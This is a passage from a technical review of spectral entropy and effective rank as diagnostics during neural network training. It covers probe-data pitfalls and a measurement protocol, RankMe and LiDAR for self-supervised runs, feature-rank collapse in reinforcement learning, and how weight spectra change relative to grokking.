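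Using the last token keeps the opening marker out of the table, but massive activations also appear on delimiters, such as punctuation. Suppose 1% of the probe sequences end on a token whose representation is 100 times as long as the others, always in the same direction. Those sequences alone would put about 99% of the variance in one direction. The final layers are less affected, because the ratio of the first token's length to that of the rest falls there from above 1,000 to below 10.

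The choice of layer can greatly change the measured spectral entropy. In Pythia 410M the main transition occurs at layer 5 for every input, so recordings from layers 4 and 6 would describe quite different states. The direction of change during training seems to depend less on the layer. Li and colleagues report that the rises and falls they found during pretraining also appear in intermediate layers, and they consider the last layer sufficient for tracking them.

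### Centring and layer normalisation

Centring means subtracting the mean representation before computing the spectrum. Without it, the mean acts as an extra direction. Suppose 100 directions each have variance 1 and the mean representation has length 30. The effective rank is 100 with centring and about 2.2 without it, because the mean accounts for 90% of the uncentred spectrum's total. If training then shifted all the representations equally, further from the origin, the uncentred effective rank would fall and the centred one would stay the same.

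There are also two ways to centre an activation table. Subtracting each neuron's mean over the inputs gives what Chun and colleagues call task dimensionality, which describes how the representations vary from input to input. Subtracting each input's mean over the neurons gives what they call neuron dimensionality. The two generally differ, and the first is the natural choice for following how a network arranges its inputs.

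Layer normalisation also changes the effective rank of activations. Many transformers apply it before each block and before the output. The standard form subtracts each representation's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then learned factors rescale each neuron. Before those factors apply, every representation has the same length, so no token can dominate because its representation is long. In the 100-token example, the effective rank is at most 1.1 before normalisation but could be as high as about 100 after it. The Pythia models use this form. OLMo-2, another family of open models that Li and colleagues study, uses a variant that rescales without subtracting the mean. Activations recorded after normalisation have therefore been processed differently in the two families.

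### Probe data

The spectrum omits directions that no probe input activates, so a probe set of only computer code could give a low effective rank for a model that uses many more directions on ordinary prose. The sampling formulas also apply only to independent inputs. Tokens from the same passage are correlated, so 15,000 tokens from 30 passages carry less information about the covariance than one token from each of 15,000 passages.

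Truong and colleagues draw their probe set from the training data, which is a risk in a study of memorisation because a network may represent memorised examples differently from new ones. To check, they compared the entropy thresholds from training and test inputs. The thresholds had a correlation of 0.998 and differed by 0.0076 on average, much less than the spread between runs (0.584 to 0.654). However, the threshold is the entropy when test accuracy reaches 99%. By then the network handles both kinds of input correctly, so this agreement is little evidence that the two sets also agree during the long plateau beforehand, when they should differ most.

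Li and colleagues report that their pretraining pattern holds when they change the number of samples, the sequence length, the dataset or the layer. They report needing roughly 10,000 samples, fewer than their main results use. They don't list centring or layer normalisation among their checks.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated their measurements on 5,000 examples each of code, web text and competition mathematics, and the results were very similar. This similarity is limited evidence of robustness, because each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the representation of the first token is identical in every prompt. If that token determines the entropy, the entropy will hardly change with the dataset, whatever happens to the representations of the actual text.

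### A protocol

Most of these problems are easy to rule out, and a measurement that follows the steps below should be hard to dismiss as an artefact. The choice of checkpoints is a separate issue.

1. Choose the probe inputs before training and record the same ones at every checkpoint. Use at least ten independent inputs per dimension if possible, which keeps the sampling error in the effective rank below about 5%.
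2. Record one token per input, not the first, and switch off dropout (the random silencing of neurons that some networks use during training).
3. Subtract each neuron's mean over the inputs. State the layer, the token position, whether the recording comes before or after layer normalisation, and whether the shares come from singular values or their squares.
4. Compute the entropy again on half of the inputs. If the difference is comparable to the change of interest, the probe set is too small.
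5. Run the same code on random Gaussian numbers in a table of the same size. The result is the highest value the set-up can realistically return.
6. Plot the share of the largest direction next to the entropy at every checkpoint. If one direction, or a handful of very long representations, holds most of the variance, report the entropy with and without it.
7. Repeat the whole curve on a second probe set from a different source and at a neighbouring layer, and compare when the changes occur as well as how large they are.

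## Rank as a health gauge in self-supervised and reinforcement learning

Several years before the work on language models, researchers in self-supervised learning and deep reinforcement learning began testing whether effective rank predicts anything, because training loss is a poor guide to progress in both fields. They used effective rank to compare finished runs and to detect trouble within a single run. It has worked reasonably well for comparing similar runs, but there is much less evidence that it gives warning of trouble within a run.

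### Dimensional collapse

A self-supervised network trained to produce matching outputs for two altered versions of an image can do so perfectly by giving every image the same output. This is called complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the outputs still differ between images but vary along far fewer directions than the layer has. The loss can be low in both cases, so a low loss doesn't rule out collapse.

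Self-supervised methods discourage collapse in different ways. SimCLR, a contrastive method, pushes the outputs for different pictures apart. VICReg adds penalties that keep the variance of each output dimension high and the correlations between dimensions low. Self-distillation methods, including DINO and I-JEPA, train a student network to match a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student that receives no gradient. In I-JEPA, the student sees part of a picture and predicts the teacher's representation of the hidden parts.

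In self-distillation, collapse can be a stable end point of training. Arbel, Terver and Ponce (2026), in *PEIRA*, analysed a simplified version in which an always-optimal linear predictor connects the two views. They proved that the all-zero output is stable, as are some solutions that keep only part of what the two views share. In their experiments on small images, self-distillation collapsed markedly when initialised with small values.

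### Choosing between finished runs

Researchers usually test a self-supervised network with a linear probe. They freeze the network, train a linear classifier on its representations and measure the classifier's accuracy. This requires labels, which self-supervised learning is meant to make unnecessary. Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe as a label-free substitute.

The argument that good accuracy requires high rank starts from the fact that a linear classifier can't add dimensions. If the representations have rank R, the table of the classifier's scores has rank at most R + 1, with the extra one coming from the constant term. With 1,000 equally common classes, the table of correct answers has 1,000 equal singular values, so scores based on representations of rank 250 can explain at most about a quarter of its squared size. This bound applies to squared error, not directly to accuracy.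 A classifier that picks the highest score can separate any number of classes arranged around a circle in two dimensions. The claim about accuracy therefore rests mostly on experiments.

Garrido and colleagues trained 110 networks with five methods and tested them on 11 image datasets. They computed the rank at the output of the projector, a small extra network used only during training, but measured the accuracy of the representations that enter it. Then they varied one training setting at a time, such as the learning rate or the weight of a loss term, and picked the run with the highest RankMe. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the runs picked this way were on average less than half a percentage point less accurate than those picked by labelled validation accuracy, and at most 1.4 points less accurate. In a sweep of VICReg's learning rate, the model selected using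 αReQ had 59.5% accuracy, compared with 68.2% using RankMe and 68.6% using labelled validation accuracy.

Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they warn against using it to compare runs of different methods. When they tuned one of VICReg's loss weights, the setting selected with RankMe reached 51.1% accuracy on a dataset of car models, compared with 55.7% for the setting selected with ImageNet labels. The correlations above 0.99 that they report are between a model's rank on ImageNet and its rank on other image collections, not between rank and accuracy.

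### High rank without useful features

The main objection to RankMe is that the rank of the representations is easy to raise without the network learning anything. *LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying the representations by a suitable matrix can change their spectrum arbitrarily. For example, rescaling them to have variance 1 along each principal axis makes the effective rank equal to the number of dimensions, but an unrestricted linear classifier can still do exactly what it could before. Even a random network can have a high effective rank. The problem is worse when the training objective itself rewards spread, as VICReg's does, because the network can add variation unrelated to the content of the images.

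Garrido and colleagues found that some VICReg runs using a projector with 8,192 outputs had a RankMe above 2,048, even though the projector received only 2,048 numbers per image. A non-linear projector can bend a 2,048-dimensional surface so that it extends into more directions, but it can't add information, so they capped RankMe at 2,048.

Thilak and colleagues propose an alternative, LiDAR, which treats each picture as its own class and the altered versions of that picture as the members of the class. One covariance matrix, Σ_b, describes how the class averages differ, and another, Σ_w, describes how versions of the same picture differ, with a small constant added to its diagonal. LiDAR is the effective rank of Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2), computed from each eigenvalue's share of their sum. A direction contributes much only if it separates pictures much more than it separates versions of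 the same picture.

Suppose ten directions each have variance 1 between pictures and 0.1 within them, while ninety others have variance 1 within pictures and none between them. The total variances are 1.1 and 1, so the ordinary effective rank is almost 100, but LiDAR is about 10. LiDAR can still count directions that are useless for later tasks, because a feature may reliably distinguish pictures without being relevant to any label.

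Thilak and colleagues compared the two measures with Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of runs that the measure and the probe accuracy rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.58 means that the two agree on 79% of pairs, and 0.82 means 91%. The table shows τ along with the ImageNet accuracy of the best run and of the run that each measure picked. Data2vec is another self-distillation method that hides part of the input.

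| Runs compared | τ, RankMe | τ, LiDAR | Best run | RankMe's pick | LiDAR's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, grid of settings | 0.58 | 0.82 | 70.6% | 56.8% | 67.9% |
| I-JEPA, random settings | 0.83 | 0.84 | 69.0% | 53.4% | 61.2% |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.55 | 60.4% | 48.7% | 59.4% |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.82 | 59.1% | 56.5% | 58.9% |

In the random search, the two measures ordered the runs almost equally well, and a variant of RankMe computed on augmented images did better than either, with a τ of 0.90. But both versions of RankMe picked a run almost 16 points worse than the best, so a measure can order most pairs of runs correctly and still be a poor way to choose the best one. These results look worse for RankMe than those of Garrido and colleagues, partly because they include two methods that the earlier study did not. Thilak and colleagues also note that a standard grid search,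 which varies one setting while keeping the others at well-tuned values, is a somewhat contrived test.

RankMe also became less informative as training went on. Among VICReg runs compared at the same epoch (one pass through the data), its τ fell from 0.45 at epoch 20 to 0.21 at epoch 100, while LiDAR's rose from 0.53 to 0.81. So a rank that helps to sort runs early in training may be of little use for comparing them at the end. LiDAR also has failures, including negative correlations with accuracy when Thilak and colleagues computed it on VICReg's high-dimensional projector outputs. They conclude that rank, however measured, is not necessarily causally linked to performance.

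### Rank within a single run

The evidence that rank can warn of trouble within a single training run is weaker. In the I-JEPA runs of Thilak and colleagues, the effective rank rose early in training and then fell quickly, and accuracy peaked far from the point of maximum rank. It would have been a mistake to stop training at the highest rank or to treat the fall as a sign of damage. RankMe followed accuracy well only in the worst of these models.

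Recent work mostly uses effective rank to check for collapse. Arbel and colleagues propose a new training objective and plot the effective rank of their networks through 100 epochs on ImageNet. Networks with weaker regularisation gained rank faster at first, but the final ranks differed by only about 2%. Mean accuracy varied by only 1.36 percentage points over a twentyfold range of regularisation strength. The final ranks are so similar that they can be used to rule out collapse but are of little help in choosing among the runs. Arbel and colleagues suggest using their training objective as the label-free indicator instead, since it correlated strongly with accuracy across checkpoints at epochs 25, 50, 75 and 100. This fits the results for LiDAR, which also draws on the training task.

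Dinh and Vo (2026) ran the most direct test of timing in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, training I-JEPA on 100,000 images and a close text equivalent on 100,000 sentences. The text model predicts the representations of hidden words from the words around them. Several words often fit, so the prediction that minimises squared error is an average of their representations, which may not correspond to any of them. The model can also reduce its error by making those representations more alike, which leads towards collapse.

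Dinh and Vo computed the effective rank from eigenvalue shares on both training and held-out data. The text model's held-out rank stayed near 4.66 from about step 2,000 until step 9,340, when the held-out loss and the rank both rose sharply. The rank then levelled off briefly and collapsed to 1.57. The healthy image model settled at a rank of 4.7 to 4.85, in a layer with 1,280 dimensions. For more than 7,000 steps before it failed, the text model had almost the same rank that the healthy model ended with, so no threshold on rank would have given useful warning.

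The text model's rank on training data rose to about 500 while its rank on held-out data collapsed, so a researcher who recorded only training examples would have thought the representation was rich. This is a much stronger reason to use held-out probe inputs than the small differences Truong and colleagues found between training and test inputs in their grokking experiments.

Another measure did differ between text and images before the failure. An estimate of how much the visible words reveal about the hidden representation stayed below 0.35 nats throughout training, while the same estimate for images rose steadily. Dinh and Vo conclude that poor predictability comes before collapse, and five text runs on different data samples showed the same order. However, all of those runs failed, so the comparison doesn't show whether the estimate would separate text runs that fail from those that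 succeed. The gap of several thousand steps also depends on the training schedule, which Dinh and Vo chose because the text model otherwise collapsed too early for them to follow the transition.

### Falling feature rank in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and value-based methods train a network to estimate the total future reward from taking each action in each situation. The correct totals are unknown, so the network learns from bootstrapped targets, each of which is the reward just received plus the network's own estimate for the next situation, usually taken from a slightly older copy of the network. These targets change as the network learns, so it must be able to fit new ones throughout training, an ability often called plasticity.

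Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that bootstrapping erodes this ability by reducing the rank of the features (the activations of the layer before the output). Their effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that together make up at least 99% of the sum of all singular values, so it is not based on entropy.

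This threshold rank can behave very differently from the exponential of the entropy. The matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has an entropy-based rank of 89, computed from singular-value shares, and a threshold rank of 100. If the large singular value grows to 100, the entropy-based rank falls to 20, but the threshold rank falls only to 99. The threshold rank depends on how many small directions remain above a tiny cutoff, so it barely changes when one direction becomes dominant. Findings about one measure may therefore not hold for the other.

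Kumar and colleagues found that the threshold rank fell after an initial learning period in simple grid mazes, Atari games and simulated robot control. On Atari, often only 20 to 100 of the 512 feature dimensions were still in use. The fall was worst in offline training, where the agent learns from a fixed log of past play, and it persisted with four times as much data. Performance generally got worse as the rank fell, and eventually both collapsed together. Rank was therefore associated with performance within runs, but it gave little or no advance warning of the collapse.

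Their control experiments point to bootstrapping as a cause. The rank did not collapse when they trained the network on the total rewards observed. It still collapsed when they reinitialised the network before every round of fitting, so a bad starting point or accumulated damage to the weights can't be the whole explanation. In the mazes, where they could compute the correct values, a linear readout of the features fitted those values worse as the rank fell.

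One of their two theoretical models explains why the loss of rank might compound. Training shrinks the estimate more along minor directions than along major ones, and the next round's targets include the shrunken estimate. Suppose each situation leads back to itself, future rewards are multiplied by 0.99 for each step of delay, and training keeps 90% of the target along one direction and 50% along another. If the rewards are equal in both directions, the first round's estimates have a ratio of 1.8 to 1. After many rounds the ratio is about 8.3 to 1, although the correct values are equal. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows how a mild preference for major directions can grow through repeated bootstrapping.

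Kumar and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse by adding a penalty equal to the squared largest singular value of the features minus the squared smallest. In offline Atari training, this improved the standard algorithm, DQN, on all 16 games, with a median gain of 74.5%. It improved CQL, an algorithm designed for offline data, on 11 of 16. When agents collected new data as they learned, the median result rose by 20.6% for Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, but fell by 11.5% for DQN itself. Kumar and colleagues say that the penalty treats a symptom. It also limits the overall size of the features, so the gains may not come from the higher rank alone.

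Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, tested the link between rank and performance on a much larger scale, using the same threshold rank. In a narrow set of Atari runs, with one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates, agents with higher rank did better. When they added other models and a wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Their long runs included 12 learning rates spanning a factor of 1,000, and 128 variations in settings such as activation functions, dataset size and additional losses. Some of these changes raised the rank without improving performance.

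The earlier correlation could therefore be real but misleading. When only the learning rate varies, it may drive both rank and performance. Changing the activation function can change the rank for unrelated reasons, in which case a low rank means different things in different networks. Gulcehre and colleagues did find a strong correlation for DQN with ReLU activations (which set negative numbers to zero) and many training steps on a fixed dataset. They also conclude that bootstrapping alone is insufficient to explain the collapse. That is compatible with the control experiments of Kumar and colleagues, because bootstrapping could be necessary for the collapse in those settings without being sufficient everywhere.

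Both studies concern networks that estimate values, so their results may not apply to algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which directly train the network that chooses actions. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses algorithms of this second kind.

Gulcehre and colleagues also describe how the rank changes within a run. In the first phase, it collapses to a very low value while the agent learns simple behaviours. In the second phase, the agent learns the more complex behaviours that earn high rewards. Some runs then enter a third phase, in which the network loses capacity and performance suffers. The first two phases occurred in every model they tested. An alarm set to detect the first large fall in rank would therefore have gone off in every run, before the agent had learned its most useful behaviours.

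## Weight spectra recorded through training

Researchers can track a weight matrix's spectrum from saved checkpoints, without a probe set. Networks start with random weights, and the spectrum of a large random matrix has a known shape, so any departure from that shape must come from training.

### Random matrices as a baseline

If the entries of a matrix are independent random numbers, its singular values fill a continuous band with sharp edges, called the bulk. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the bulk of a matrix with N rows, M ≤ N columns and entries of variance 1/N runs from 1 − √(M/N) to 1 + √(M/N). The same law accounts for the error that a small probe set introduces, since a table of independent activations is also a random matrix.

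A freshly initialised matrix therefore starts below full effective rank. A 128 × 128 matrix has an effective rank of about 103 when computed from shares of the singular values, and about 78 from shares of their squares.

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) compares the weight spectra of trained networks with the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices. It treats each weight matrix W as random noise plus a learned signal and sorts the eigenvalue spectra of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W, into "5+1 phases". In the random-like phase, the spectrum still fits the law. In bleeding-out, some eigenvalues move just past the edge of the bulk, and in bulk+spikes, a few lie well outside it. In bulk-decay, the bulk no longer keeps its shape, and in the heavy-tailed phase, no boundary separates signal from noise. The "+1" is rank collapse,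 a pathological state in which one or a few huge eigenvalues dominate.

Martin and Mahoney found that older and smaller image networks had a few eigenvalues outside a random bulk, while nearly all the large ones they examined, including AlexNet and Inception, had heavy-tailed spectra. The weight matrices of these large networks had a reduced stable rank but were still full rank. They use matrix entropy, ordinary rank, stable rank and a new measure based on the random bulk to track "self-regularisation", the constraint that training places on the weights even without an explicit penalty.

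The phases are ordered by the amount of self-regularisation, but a network doesn't have to pass through them in order. Much of the evidence for them comes from comparing differently trained networks. When Martin and Mahoney trained a small network with batch sizes from 500 down to 2, the spectra of its fully connected layers moved gradually from random-like to heavy-tailed as the batches shrank, and accuracy on new images improved. Batch size may have caused both changes, and this kind of comparison can't show which came first.

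### How a learned direction appears in the spectrum

Suppose training adds a single learned direction of strength s to a square random matrix whose bulk of singular values ends at 2. If s is below 1, the largest singular value stays at 2. Above 1, it leaves the bulk and moves to s + 1/s, so a learned direction of strength 2 appears at 2.5. This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. Training doesn't add learned directions to fixed, independent noise, so the threshold is only a guide, but it means a learned direction can grow for some time without noticeably changing the spectrum.

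A single direction has little effect on the entropy even after it detaches from the bulk. If the largest singular value of the 128-by-128 matrix grows from 2 to 10, the effective rank computed from singular-value shares falls only from about 103 to about 92. A large fall in weight entropy therefore requires the bulk to shrink relative to the signal, which weight decay can cause.

Weight decay alone shrinks every singular value by the same factor, which leaves the spectral entropy unchanged. It lowers the entropy only when the loss gradient keeps some singular values from shrinking. For example, the entropy of a matrix with 128 equal singular values would fall if, from step 0, the gradient held ten of them at their original size while weight decay multiplied the other 118 by 0.999 at each step.

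| Steps of decay | Effective rank, singular-value shares | Effective rank, squared shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 128 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 89 |
| 2,000 | 89 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 48 | 12 |
| 4,000 | 25 | 10 |

The network settled on its ten directions at step 0, but the entropy computed from singular values has barely changed 1,000 steps later. The entropy computed from squared singular values reaches each value in half the time, because squaring doubles the rate at which the small shares decay. Two researchers recording the same run could therefore report lags that differ by a factor of two.

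The natural unit of time here is the pruning time, 1 / (learning rate × weight decay). This is the number of steps in which a weight loses almost two thirds of its size if the gradient does not maintain it. In the example it is 1,000 steps. Pruning time varies greatly between experiments, which explains much of the disagreement about timing.

### Falling rank across architectures

The doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) contains the broadest survey of weight spectra during training, which Yunis first published with colleagues in 2024. The survey covers image classifiers, image generators, speech recognition networks and transformer language models. Across these models, the effective rank of the weight matrices falls during training. The thesis also connects the behaviour of singular values and singular vectors to memorisation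 and to "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that train well by themselves. These subnetworks preserve the leading singular vectors of the final network.

According to Truong's discussion of the 2024 paper, the smaller singular values disappeared under strong weight decay and remained without it. The paper reported that in networks that grok, the drop in validation loss coincides with all the weight matrices reaching low-rank solutions at once.

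If weights become low-rank at the same time as the model generalises, weight entropy could be a sign of the transition but would give no advance warning. Several papers from 2026 examine the timing more closely, and not all of them find that the two coincide.

### Timing in networks that grok

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained two kinds of network on addition modulo 97 and computed effective rank from singular-value shares. The networks were an MLP with 128 hidden units, trained with squared error, and a one-layer transformer with strong weight decay, trained with cross-entropy. The paper takes the start of grokking to be the first logged step with at least 95% test accuracy. The table gives averages for the MLP's first weight matrix and for the matrix that feeds the transformer's MLP block. For the transformer, the fall in effective rank is measured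 from step 4,000.

| | MLP, 15 runs | Transformer, 29 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy reaches 99% | step 9,133 | by step 250 |
| Onset of grokking | step 12,633 | step 11,914 |
| Effective rank starts to fall | 6,367 steps after onset | 1,888 steps before onset |
| Steepest fall | 9,667 steps after onset | 905 steps after onset |
| Share of the fall after onset | 99% | 63% |
| Size of the fall | about 10% | about 60% |
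| Fall in networks that never grokked | about 1% | 15 to 23% |

The effective rank of the MLP's first matrix was 114.6 at the start of training, rose slightly to about 116 during memorisation, and was still there when test accuracy passed 95%. It then fell to 104 by the end. In all 45 MLP runs, including 30 on two other tasks, the rank fell only after the network had generalised, so the drop could not have been used to predict generalisation.

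Between steps 10,000 and 20,000, test accuracy rose from 37% to 100%, while the effective rank fell only from 115.7 to 114.4. Over the same period, the overlap between the leading singular directions and their final positions rose from 0.81 to 0.93, compared with 0.77 for unrelated directions. The directions rotated while their strengths barely changed, and entropy can't detect the rotation because it depends only on the strengths.

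The later fall in the MLP's effective rank was a side effect of the optimiser and came with no change in accuracy. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After the MLP had generalised, its gradients became so small that this constant dominated the divisor, and the updates amounted to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000. The largest singular value then roughly doubled, while the weakest 63 directions kept their size. When Mehendale and Chopra continued three of the runs with a constant 100 times larger, the effective rank stayed near 118 and test accuracy stayed at 100%.

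Weight decay also had the opposite effect to the one expected from the pruning account. The MLP's effective rank fell by 14.9% without weight decay but by only 0.5% with ten times the default amount, because decay restrained the growth of the leading directions. At the default setting, the pruning time is 100,000 steps, the length of the whole run, so decay had little time to remove anything.

### The transformer's two falls

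The transformer's effective rank fell twice. The early fall began at the start of training, as the random initial weights faded. By step 4,000, four times the transformer's pruning time of 1,000 steps, these weights had shrunk to 2% of their original size, and the effective rank had levelled off at about 60% of its initial value. Mehendale and Chopra found that the early fall happens whether or not the network later groks, so they excluded it from their timing. It is no more useful as a warning sign than the early collapse that Gulcehre and colleagues saw in reinforcement learning.

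The timing of the later fall is correlated with the onset of grokking. The onset ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000, and its correlation with the step where the fall was steepest was 0.99. All the networks had memorised their training data within 250 steps, so a fall caused by memorisation would have come at roughly the same step in every run. Mehendale and Chopra defined the measure on one set of runs and then applied it to 15 new ones, where the steepest fall came 850 steps after the onset on average.

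Whether this fall comes before the change in behaviour depends on which point in the rise of test accuracy counts as the change. The fall starts almost 1,900 steps before accuracy reaches 95%, but when it starts, accuracy has already passed 10% in 28 of the 29 runs and averages 34%. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression doesn't start before the rise in test accuracy. That is a fair summary, though they date the start to the step where the fall reaches a fifth of its maximum speed, which could miss a slower beginning.

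The spectrum also did not show in advance which networks would generalise. At step 5,000, before any had done so, the runs that later grokked needed an average of 73.5 singular directions to account for 99% of the sum of the matrix's squared singular values. The only run with the same settings that never grokked needed 75. The other six failed runs had weaker weight decay, so the comparison is limited, but it does not support weight rank as a predictor.

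To check that the falling rank reflected a change in the computation, Mehendale and Chopra removed the weakest singular directions from one matrix at a time in saved checkpoints until the network's outputs changed by more than 10%. Each matrix needed 27 to 53 directions three thousand steps before the onset, but only 9 to 14 three thousand steps after it. They call this narrowing "subspace crystallization". It happened at about the same time as the loss of the memorising components, which Nanda and colleagues described as the cleanup phase.

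The final count fits the trigonometric mechanism. The transformer concentrates on about four frequencies, each with a cosine direction and a sine direction, so eight directions should suffice. The MLP spreads its weights over most of the 48 available frequencies, leaving few unused directions to prune. When Mehendale and Chopra trained an MLP with cross-entropy and the transformer's pruning time of 1,000 steps, it grokked quickly but still ended with an effective rank of about 116 out of 128. Weight decay therefore lowers the rank only if the solution leaves directions unused.

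They also counted how many directions the MLP needed to keep 99% of its test accuracy. This count fell from about 110 to 65 shortly after grokking because the correct answer's margin over the others grew, so the network could lose more directions before its predictions changed. The drop can be mistaken for compression, but the outputs still depended on about 122 directions.

### Rank at the moment of grokking

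The lag was much longer in Truong's networks. In MLPs trained on arithmetic modulo 59, the effective rank of the embedding matrix, computed from squared shares, settled 17,000 to 18,000 steps after test accuracy reached 90%, roughly as long as the networks took to grok. At grokking, the effective rank was typically three to five times its final value. In the networks that grokked fastest, it fell from about 50 to about 7.

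Measuring effective rank only at grokking can also hide differences between networks. Truong held the total size of the weights fixed, at a different level for each group of runs. Two groups at neighbouring levels had effective ranks of 46 and 48 at grokking. By the end of training, the first had fallen only to 42 and the second to 12.

Truong presents the lag as a correction to the claim by Yunis and colleagues that low rank coincides with the drop in validation loss. The two findings conflict less than this suggests, because Truong dates compression to the point at which the rank has completed 90% of its fall after grokking, a definition that almost guarantees a lag. Mehendale and Chopra date the start of the fall and its steepest point. All three reports are consistent with a fall that begins as test accuracy rises and takes 20,000 steps to finish.

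The amount of compression that precedes grokking depends on the architecture. In Truong's transformer without layer normalisation, 87% of the fall in the embedding's effective rank had happened by the grokking step. The figure for the embedding in Mehendale and Chopra's transformer was similar, at 78%, if the fall includes the fading of the initial weights. In Truong's MLP it was 66%. Adding layer normalisation alone to Truong's transformer lowered its figure from 87% to 25%.

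It isn't clear why layer normalisation delays compression. Truong tested the idea that it makes a layer insensitive to the scale of its inputs, so the network can predict correctly before its weights have settled. Truong rescaled only the embedded inputs and rejected the idea under criteria fixed in advance, because 90% of the compression still came before grokking. The comparison used few seeds, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The direction of the effect still matters beyond grokking, because most modern transformers use some form of normalisation, and their weight spectra may lag more than those of the simplified models in which researchers usually study this.

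### The gap between the leading singular values

The evidence so far comes from modular arithmetic. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, studied two other tasks. In the Dyck task, a small transformer trained on just 50 strings of brackets predicts how deeply nested each position in a string is. In SCAN, a larger transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

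Xu measured the gap between the largest and second-largest singular values of an attention matrix. This gap is a cruder measure than spectral entropy because it uses only two singular values, but it should widen as one direction comes to dominate. It rose from 0.03 to as much as 1.89 on Dyck, and from 0.03 to between 0.19 and 0.62 on SCAN. In both cases the gap was still small when the networks grokked, and it kept growing long afterwards. Xu concludes that the widening results from weight decay acting on a network that has already generalised.

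The pruning times support the same conclusion. On SCAN, the learning rate was 0.0001 and the weight decay 1, which gives a pruning time of 10,000 steps. These networks grokked at steps 2,500 to 4,000, when a weight shrinking through decay alone would still have had 67 to 78% of its original size, so weight decay had not had enough time to remove the weak directions. On Dyck, the pruning time was 1,000 steps and the networks grokked between steps 600 and 1,400, so a good part of the initial weights remained there too.

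Xu used three seeds per task and one value of weight decay. The control runs had no weight decay, and none of them grokked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of weight decay from that of grokking. Mehendale and Chopra trained transformers that memorised under weight decay without generalising, which are a better control.

The same paper does report an early signal in how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. This quantity reflects the curvature of the loss and is not a property of the weight spectrum. On both tasks, it rose before grokking in every run where Xu could detect a rise.

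### Spectra of the updates

The entropy of a weight matrix reflects everything training has added to it so far, so a recent change in what the network is learning is hard to see among the effects of thousands of earlier steps. One way around this is to compute the spectrum of the weight updates instead.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, tracked the spectrum of weight changes during training on six operations modulo 97. At each step, Xu took the last 20 changes to the attention weights, computed the dot product of every pair, and found the eigenvalues of the resulting 20-by-20 matrix. The gap between the second and third eigenvalues shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that grokked. It didn't shrink in any of the 12 runs on the same operations without weight decay. No run grokked the other two operations, but the gap shrank comparably in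 one of their six runs with weight decay and in none of the six without it.

That separates the groups well, but the decline compares values from early in training with values after grokking, so it doesn't establish a lead time. The gap also isn't normalised. If every update became about six times smaller with no change in the shape of the spectrum, the gap would shrink about 40-fold, the average decline Xu found. The entropy of the same eigenvalues wouldn't change in that case, so it would be a more convincing test of whether the updates concentrate in fewer directions.

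On Dyck and SCAN, Xu found that this gap was 4.5 to 50 times smaller at the grokking step than at its peak before grokking. The update spectrum therefore changes by the time of the transition, earlier than the weight spectrum does on the same tasks. But the timing is coarse. Most of the Dyck calculations used three successive changes between checkpoints 200 steps apart, so each value covers 600 steps in networks that grokked within 1,400.

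A related measure is the share of the weights' movement from their starting point that lies along a single line. In one run on Dyck, this share peaked at step 600 and then declined. The paper counts this as a lead of 2,300 steps, because test accuracy first stayed above 98% at step 2,900. Elsewhere the paper dates grokking to the first step with 95% accuracy, which is step 600 for the same seed and learning rate, so by that criterion the lead is zero. On SCAN, the share kept rising through grokking, so the measure did not move in the same direction on both tasks.

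### When to measure

On this evidence, changes in weight spectra mostly coincide with generalisation or lag behind it. In transformers with strong weight decay, the fall specific to grokking begins while test accuracy is rising. In other settings it begins afterwards, and it usually takes thousands of steps to finish. The main exception is Xu's modular arithmetic networks, where the two largest singular values of the attention matrices became nearly equal for a time before grokking and separated as the network generalised. But the leading singular values of a random matrix are also normally close together. On Dyck the top three were 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34 at initialisation, so near-equality alone would be a poor warning sign.

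Mehendale and Chopra found one weight measure that changes early but also gives false alarms. It scores how closely each hidden unit's weights follow a single wave, as they should in the trigonometric solution. The score rose before grokking in nearly every run, but it also rose in all seven transformers that never grokked and in all five MLPs trained on random labels, where there was nothing to generalise. Separate experiments test whether compression causes grokking by forcing the rank down early.

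Working out the pruning time before training starts helps in planning when to record weight spectra. Checkpoints from the first few pruning times will mostly record the fading of the initial weights. A run that stops soon after the behaviour changes will miss much of the compression, and runs compared at the step where each one groks will be at different stages of compression. Recording needs to continue until the curve is flat, and Truong warns that the curve may change again even after a flat stretch. In MLPs with weak weight decay, the embedding's effective rank was about 22 at grokking and stayed there for a long time. Much later, the total size of the weights roughly doubled and the rank fell to about 4.

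## Activation entropy before delayed generalisation in small models

Activation spectra might change earlier in training than weight spectra, and the boldest claim for spectral entropy as a warning sign is about activations. Truong and colleagues report that the entropy of a small transformer's representations collapses before grokking in every run, predictably enough to forecast when grokking will happen. Their recordings show entropy falling while test accuracy is still near chance, but their claims about a threshold and a forecast are much less well supported.

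### Ten transformers learning addition

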